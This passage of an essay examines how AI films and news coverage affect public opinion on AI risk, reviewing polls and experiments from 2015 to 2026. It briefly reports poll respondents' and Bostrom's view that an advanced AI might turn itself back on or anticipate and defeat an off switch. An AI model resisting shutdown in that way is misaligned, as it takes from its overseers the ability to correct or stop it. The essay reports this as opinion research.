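Films still serve as news pegs for AI risk. *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary co-directed by Daniel Roher, premiered at Sundance in January 2026. Roher was about to become a father and wanted to know what world his child would live in, so he interviewed AI executives, researchers and critics. Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), broadcast on 8 October, used the film to introduce a discussion of AI risk, but also cited the hacks and other incidents since its release, which had made the months-old film topical again.

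The other guest was Tristan Harris, who appears in the film and co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a group that campaigns on the effects of technology. Three weeks earlier, the center had told supporters in *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) that the film's wider release was a "huge opportunity to accelerate public understanding of AI". Hawking and his co-authors had tried something similar with *Transcendence*, but they had to correct the film before they could use it, whereas Harris could promote a film in which he made the argument himself.

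The linguist Emily Bender, whom Roher interviewed, thought his documentary misled people. In *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, Muldowney and Bender (2026) called it "a vehicle for hype of the doomer-booster variety", meaning that it gave too much room to people who predict disaster and people who promise wonders. They also suspected that Roher had taken most of his experts from a list in TIME magazine. In 2015 Erik Sofge had complained that journalists quoted celebrities and ignored experts. Bender's complaint, about which experts a director picks, is harder to settle because the experts themselves disagree.

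A second documentary, Nick Holt's *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About*, played at the Tribeca festival in June. In a review, Weitzman (2026) found it "enlightening – and anxiety-provoking" and advised readers not to trust the title.

Luca Guadagnino's *Artificial*, the drama among the year's AI films, also centres on real people rather than an invented robot. Andrew Garfield plays Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Yura Borisov plays Sutskever, a scientist who left the company after disputes over safety. Zacharek (2026) reviewed the film for TIME in October, in *'Artificial' Is a Hugely Entertaining Movie About Despair for the Future*. Reviewers of *Ex Machina* had to look outside the film for a real person who was worried about AI, whereas *Artificial* has one among its main characters.

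## What films and alarming news did to public opinion

Polls taken while the films were coming out show what Americans thought about AI, which article counts can't. Monmouth University pollsters interviewed 1,005 adults by telephone between 30 March and 2 April 2015, a few weeks after *Chappie* opened and eight days before *Ex Machina* reached American cinemas. Of those adults, 16% were very worried and another 28% somewhat worried that machines with AI could one day threaten the existence of the human race.

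That is a lot of people, but the interviewers had suggested the idea to them by describing AI as computers "being able to think for themselves" and asking whether such machines would hurt jobs and the quality of life. Even someone who had never thought about the matter could answer "somewhat worried".

About a third of the sample had heard nothing about recent developments in AI, and 47% of them were worried, compared with 44% of those who had heard a lot. If news coverage had been frightening people, one would expect those who had heard a lot to be clearly more worried. But education may be hiding an effect. College graduates had heard more about AI than people with a high school education or less, but fewer of them were worried (28% against 54%).

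Some of the pessimism was older than the warnings. In 1987, three years after the first *Terminator* film, the polling firm Cambridge Reports asked whether AI would do society more harm than good, and 39% said it would. Monmouth's figure in 2015 was 42%. The share expecting more good than harm changed more, falling from 20% to 11%, but two polls 28 years apart can't show when or why it fell.

### Favourite films and off buttons

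Interviewers for CBS News' *60 Minutes/Vanity Fair poll* (2016) asked 1,021 adults that February to pick the best film about AI. *I, Robot*, from 2004, came first with 27%, and *The Terminator* second with 18%. *Ex Machina*, the only film of 2014–2016 in the published results, got 4%. One person in five hadn't seen any of the films. People may have seen films they didn't pick, so the poll doesn't show how large an audience *Ex Machina* had. It does suggest that when journalists mentioned killer robots in 2015, many readers would have pictured a film ten or thirty years old.

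The pollsters also asked where people would hide from a robot army. Stephen Hawking's house was the choice of 3%, and 14% said they would welcome their new robot overlords. The question was a joke, but it paired Hawking with a film plot, much as the reviewers had. A question about off buttons was closer to the real argument. Most people (68%) wanted every device with AI to have one, while 15% thought a button would be pointless because the machines would turn themselves back on. Bostrom also expected an off switch to fail, because the machine would anticipate the attempt to use it.

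In the same poll, 30% thought artificial intelligence was a greater threat to humanity than human intelligence, and about two-thirds thought the reverse. A year later the polling company Morning Consult asked 2,200 Americans whether AI was "humanity's greatest threat", and half agreed. Opinion may have shifted in between, but the wording probably explains much of the difference, because only the first question asked people to compare AI with another threat. Differently worded polls are therefore a poor guide to whether worry was growing.

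### The same question eight years later

Monmouth's pollsters avoided that problem by repeating their own questions in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, with a smaller sample of 805 adults (Monmouth University Poll, 2023).

| Answer | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard a lot about recent developments in AI | 12% | 35% |
| AI would do more harm than good | 42% | 41% |
| Very worried about a threat to human existence | 16% | 25% |
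| Somewhat worried | 28% | 30% |
| Not too worried | 28% | 28% |
| Not at all worried | 27% | 16% |

The share of people worried about extinction rose from 44% to 55%, more than the margins of error can easily explain, but people did not become more negative about AI overall. As in 2015, those who had heard a lot about AI were about as worried as everyone else.

Part of the rise may have come before ChatGPT, which is an obvious explanation for it. *Media Messages and U.S. Public Opinion about Artificial Intelligence* reports that in March 2020 more than half of Americans already worried that AI might eventually threaten human existence. That figure comes from a national online survey supervised by University of Delaware researchers, while Monmouth polled by telephone, so the results aren't strictly comparable. If they are roughly right, much of the increase came between 2015 and 2020. The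 films and five more years of news about AI could both have contributed. No poll with this wording exists from before the films, and Monmouth's first came out in the middle of them, so nobody can compare opinion before and after.

In March 2025, 67% of the 2,351 adults polled by CBS News (2025) said they had a good understanding of what AI is, though people tend to overestimate their own understanding. Still, a film now competes with what they have read about AI or learned by using it, more than it did when a third of the public had heard nothing about AI.

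### An article about gadgets

Polls show what people think but not what changed their minds. To find that out, researchers have to give similar people different things to read. Obozintsev tried this in *From Skynet to Siri* (2018), a master's thesis at the University of Delaware, after studying how the news presented AI.

She took a random sample of 64 items published between 2007 and 2017, 58 from the New York Times, the Washington Post and USA Today and six from CNN. She recorded which frames, or angles on the issue, each item used. The most common was "social progress", in which AI solves problems and improves lives. It appeared in 43 items, or 67% (the thesis gives 57%, an arithmetic error). The "Pandora's box" frame, in which a technology runs out of control, appeared in 21. Five of the nine items that mentioned a fictional AI used the Pandora's box frame. That fits the idea that journalists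 turn to films when a story is alarming, but nine items are very few, and two people coding the same stories often disagreed about which ones had the Pandora's box frame.

For the experiment, she edited a New York Times column about gadgets that detect emotions into four versions. One had a passage on benefits, such as better medical treatment, one had a passage on dangers, one had both, and one had neither. About 300 communication students could take part for extra credit in March 2018, and 176 did by her count, although her statistical tests imply 184. Two-thirds were women and most were white.

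The alarming version is fairly mild. It describes the range of "ethical and privacy concerns" as enormous and gives hypothetical examples, such as an insurer raising its fees for customers who seem depressed or an employer giving more work to bored staff. It also raises the possibility that machines might use people's feelings to sell them things. Nothing in it concerns extinction or a machine that people can't switch off, so the experiment can't show how readers respond to Hawking's warning.

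The students then rated how enthusiastic, hopeful, worried and afraid they felt on a four-point scale. They also judged whether AI was safe, whether it would do more harm than good and whether it might threaten the human race. Finally, they said how far they agreed with seven statements, such as that machines may become smart enough to control humans. Neither passage had a clear effect by itself. Together, the two passages raised positive feelings (enthusiasm and hope), which was the only significant result. Obozintsev suggests that admitting the dangers made the benefits more believable.

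The evidence for this is weak, though the idea is plausible. If the articles made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this strong about 3% of the time (p = 0.03). The thesis reports more than thirty such tests, so one or two would probably pass the usual 5% threshold by luck.

The lack of other effects isn't strong evidence either. With so few students, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, and a single short article seldom changes opinions that much. Obozintsev also didn't check that the students had read the article.

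### "Robot apocalypse"

Obozintsev asked the students what they thought of when they heard or read about AI, and most described some threat to humanity, whichever version they had been given. They had just read about gadgets that notice moods, but their answers included "Robot apocalypse", "Robots taking over the world" and "Skynet / The Terminator movies". One student worried that people might be unable to shut such a technology down because of the intelligence behind it, which is close to the problem of loss of control.

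The article itself may have caused some of this. All four versions, including the one meant to be neutral, contain the sentence "It sounds like a science-fiction movie, and in some ways it is." The students had also just rated how worried and afraid they felt. When researchers asked 1,936 adults in the 2020 national survey for the first thing that came to mind about AI, the answers were much less alarming. According to *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022), nearly half gave a general answer such as "robots" or "computers". Another 13% mentioned some danger and 11% mentioned science fiction. Only 35 people, fewer than 2%, named the Terminator or Skynet, and 56 said that AI would take over or end the world.

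Even the students who named Skynet may have got the idea from newspapers, which also mention it, rather than from films. *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025), a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, examined how British news outlets present AI as an existential risk. Horváthová noticed that news stories often refer to fiction that once seemed purely speculative, and asked how far the fears are "mere echoes of science fiction". She used critical discourse analysis, reading selected articles closely to see whose views they include, whose they leave out and whose interests the language serves. The dissertation draws on scholars who argue that AI's critics, like its promoters, help to build a myth around it, and that such myths can raise a company's value.

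A close reading can show how a journalist constructs a story, but not what readers took from it. It also can't settle whether the fear is justified, since a warning may be correct even if it resembles a film or helps a company's share price. The dissertation also wrongly describes the Future of Life Institute, which received Musk's $10 million, as Bostrom's. Bostrom directed a different institute.

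### A warning beside a picture of Ultron

One experiment comes fairly close to testing the pairing of films with warnings. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*. They ran it as part of the 2020 survey, using a national sample. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. Some then read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, some that it "could spell the end of humanity", some both and some neither. The warning is very close to what Hawking told the BBC, but it credits the view only to "some".

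The researchers also showed each participant the Amazon and Apple voice assistants, two friendly household robots, three film villains (Skynet, the Terminator and Ultron), or no picture. With four texts and four picture options, there were sixteen combinations. Participants then said whether they supported developing AI, paying for research on it with public money, and banning it. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4, where 4 meant strong support for AI.

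People who read only the hopeful text averaged 2.59, and those who read only the warning averaged 2.41. Neither average differed significantly from the 2.50 for people who read just the definition. The pictures had no clear effect by themselves. A picture of a Terminator may therefore not change opinion much when the text is calm, which is mildly reassuring for anyone who, like Max Tegmark, was irritated by pictures of gun-toting robots beside articles about AI research.

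But the effect of the text depended on the picture. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the warning with the film villains, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw the hopeful text with the voice assistants. Bingaman and colleagues think that a matching picture helped people decide what the text implied. These two groups differed in both text and picture, so the gap of about half a point doesn't measure the effect of adding Ultron to a warning. Comparing the highest and lowest of sixteen groups also exaggerates the difference. With about 120 people in each group, chance alone would typically put the highest and lowest about 0.3 apart. Still, one would have predicted that these two combinations would be the extremes, and the overall test for an interaction between text and picture was significant, though the effect was small.

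The researchers measured support for AI, which is a poor proxy for belief in the risk. Stuart Russell might well score high on support because he has spent his career developing AI, yet he worries that it could cause human extinction. A reader could also turn against AI because Ultron is spiteful, and never learn that a machine might do harm without spite.

### Do science fiction fans fear AI?

In the 2020 survey, frequent viewers of science fiction were friendlier to AI than people who didn't watch it, the opposite of what we would expect if films taught people to fear AI. The University of Delaware's *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors impacting views* (2020) reports that 67% of frequent viewers wanted more done to develop AI, against 55% of people who didn't watch science fiction. Paul Brewer, one of the researchers, found this "particularly fascinating" given how badly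 AI behaves in so many films.

The link between science fiction and support for AI was no longer significant when Brewer and colleagues accounted for education, income, gender, politics, religion and several other factors. The link does not show that the films won viewers over. People who already like technology may choose to watch science fiction, or a third factor, such as education, may affect both.

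They also went back to 1,205 of the same people about six months later to study how their opinions had changed. Among people with the same initial opinion of AI, those who followed technology news almost daily ended up about 0.3 points more supportive, on the five-point scale, than those who rarely followed it. This makes sense, since news about AI was more often hopeful than alarming. The corresponding difference for science fiction was about 0.06 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Watching science fiction also didn't make people more likely to mention dangers when asked about AI, though it did make them more likely to mention films.

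The average may hide opposite effects. Among people who regularly followed technology news, the predicted score was 2.89 for science fiction fans and 2.30 for people who never watched it. Among people who never followed such news, the two groups had almost the same score. But fans who often talked about technology with friends and family had a lower predicted score (1.77) than fans who never did (2.65). Brewer and colleagues suggest that frightening machines make better topics of conversation than helpful ones. All these combinations together explained less than one percentage point of the variation in opinions, so they are better treated as hypotheses for another study than as facts.

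Following the same people over time gives stronger evidence than a single survey, but it can't rule out every other cause. It is also badly suited to measuring the effect a film had years earlier. Anyone whom *The Terminator* frightened in 1984, or *Ex Machina* in 2015, was already frightened at the first interview, and the researchers could detect only changes between March and autumn 2020. Their question also grouped all science fiction together, so a fan of *Star Trek*, with its kindly android Data, counted the same as a fan of *The Terminator*.

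Later surveys have the same limits and mostly similar results. Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2025), in *Artists or art thieves*, surveyed 1,035 Americans about AI image generators and found that science fiction viewers were more supportive of them but also more likely to expect them to take jobs. Bingaman and Tellesen (2025), in *The Future of Farming*, found that heavy science fiction viewing was associated with support for AI in agriculture among Californians. Choi, Lee and colleagues found that American adults who had come across more information about AI in the media supported it more, particularly if they felt more anger and less hope about it. None of these results fits the simple account that the media frighten people into opposing AI.

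### How to test the pairing itself

None of these researchers gave people an article that combined a film with a named scientist's warning. An experiment could do this with six versions of one short article, all quoting Hawking on the end of the human race. Two would mention no film, two would open with a film about a dangerous machine, such as *Age of Ultron*, and two would open with a film about a kind one, such as *Chappie*. One version in each pair would add a paragraph on misspecified goals after the quotation. A seventh group would read about a film without any warning, to separate the film's effect from that of Hawking's warning.

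After people read the article, the researchers should first ask them an open question about why an advanced AI might harm people, if it might at all. They would then ask Monmouth's question about extinction, whether the subject seemed like serious science, and whether the reader favoured safety research or a ban. Asking about worry first, as Obozintsev did, could affect what people write. Coders who didn't know which version a person had read would sort the open answers into malice, self-improvement, badly chosen goals, human misuse and so on. A short quiz would show who had read the article, and a second interview some weeks later would show whether any effect lasted.

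The experiment would have to be large. Bingaman and colleagues calculated a gap of 0.17 standard deviations between readers of their hopeful and alarming texts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, researchers would need about 540 readers per version, whereas Obozintsev had about 45. Testing whether the explanation helps more when a film is present would take roughly twice as many readers per version as the 540, if the difference in its effect with and without a film were equally small.

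Even a large experiment of this kind couldn't show whether films bring in extra readers, because participants read whatever the researchers give them. To measure reach, a news site would have to randomly show each visitor one of two headlines for the same article, only one of which named the film. It could then count how many people opened each version and ask some of them what they had learned. A test with a new film would differ from one that an editor could have run with *Ex Machina* in April 2015, because readers may now have talked to a chatbot.
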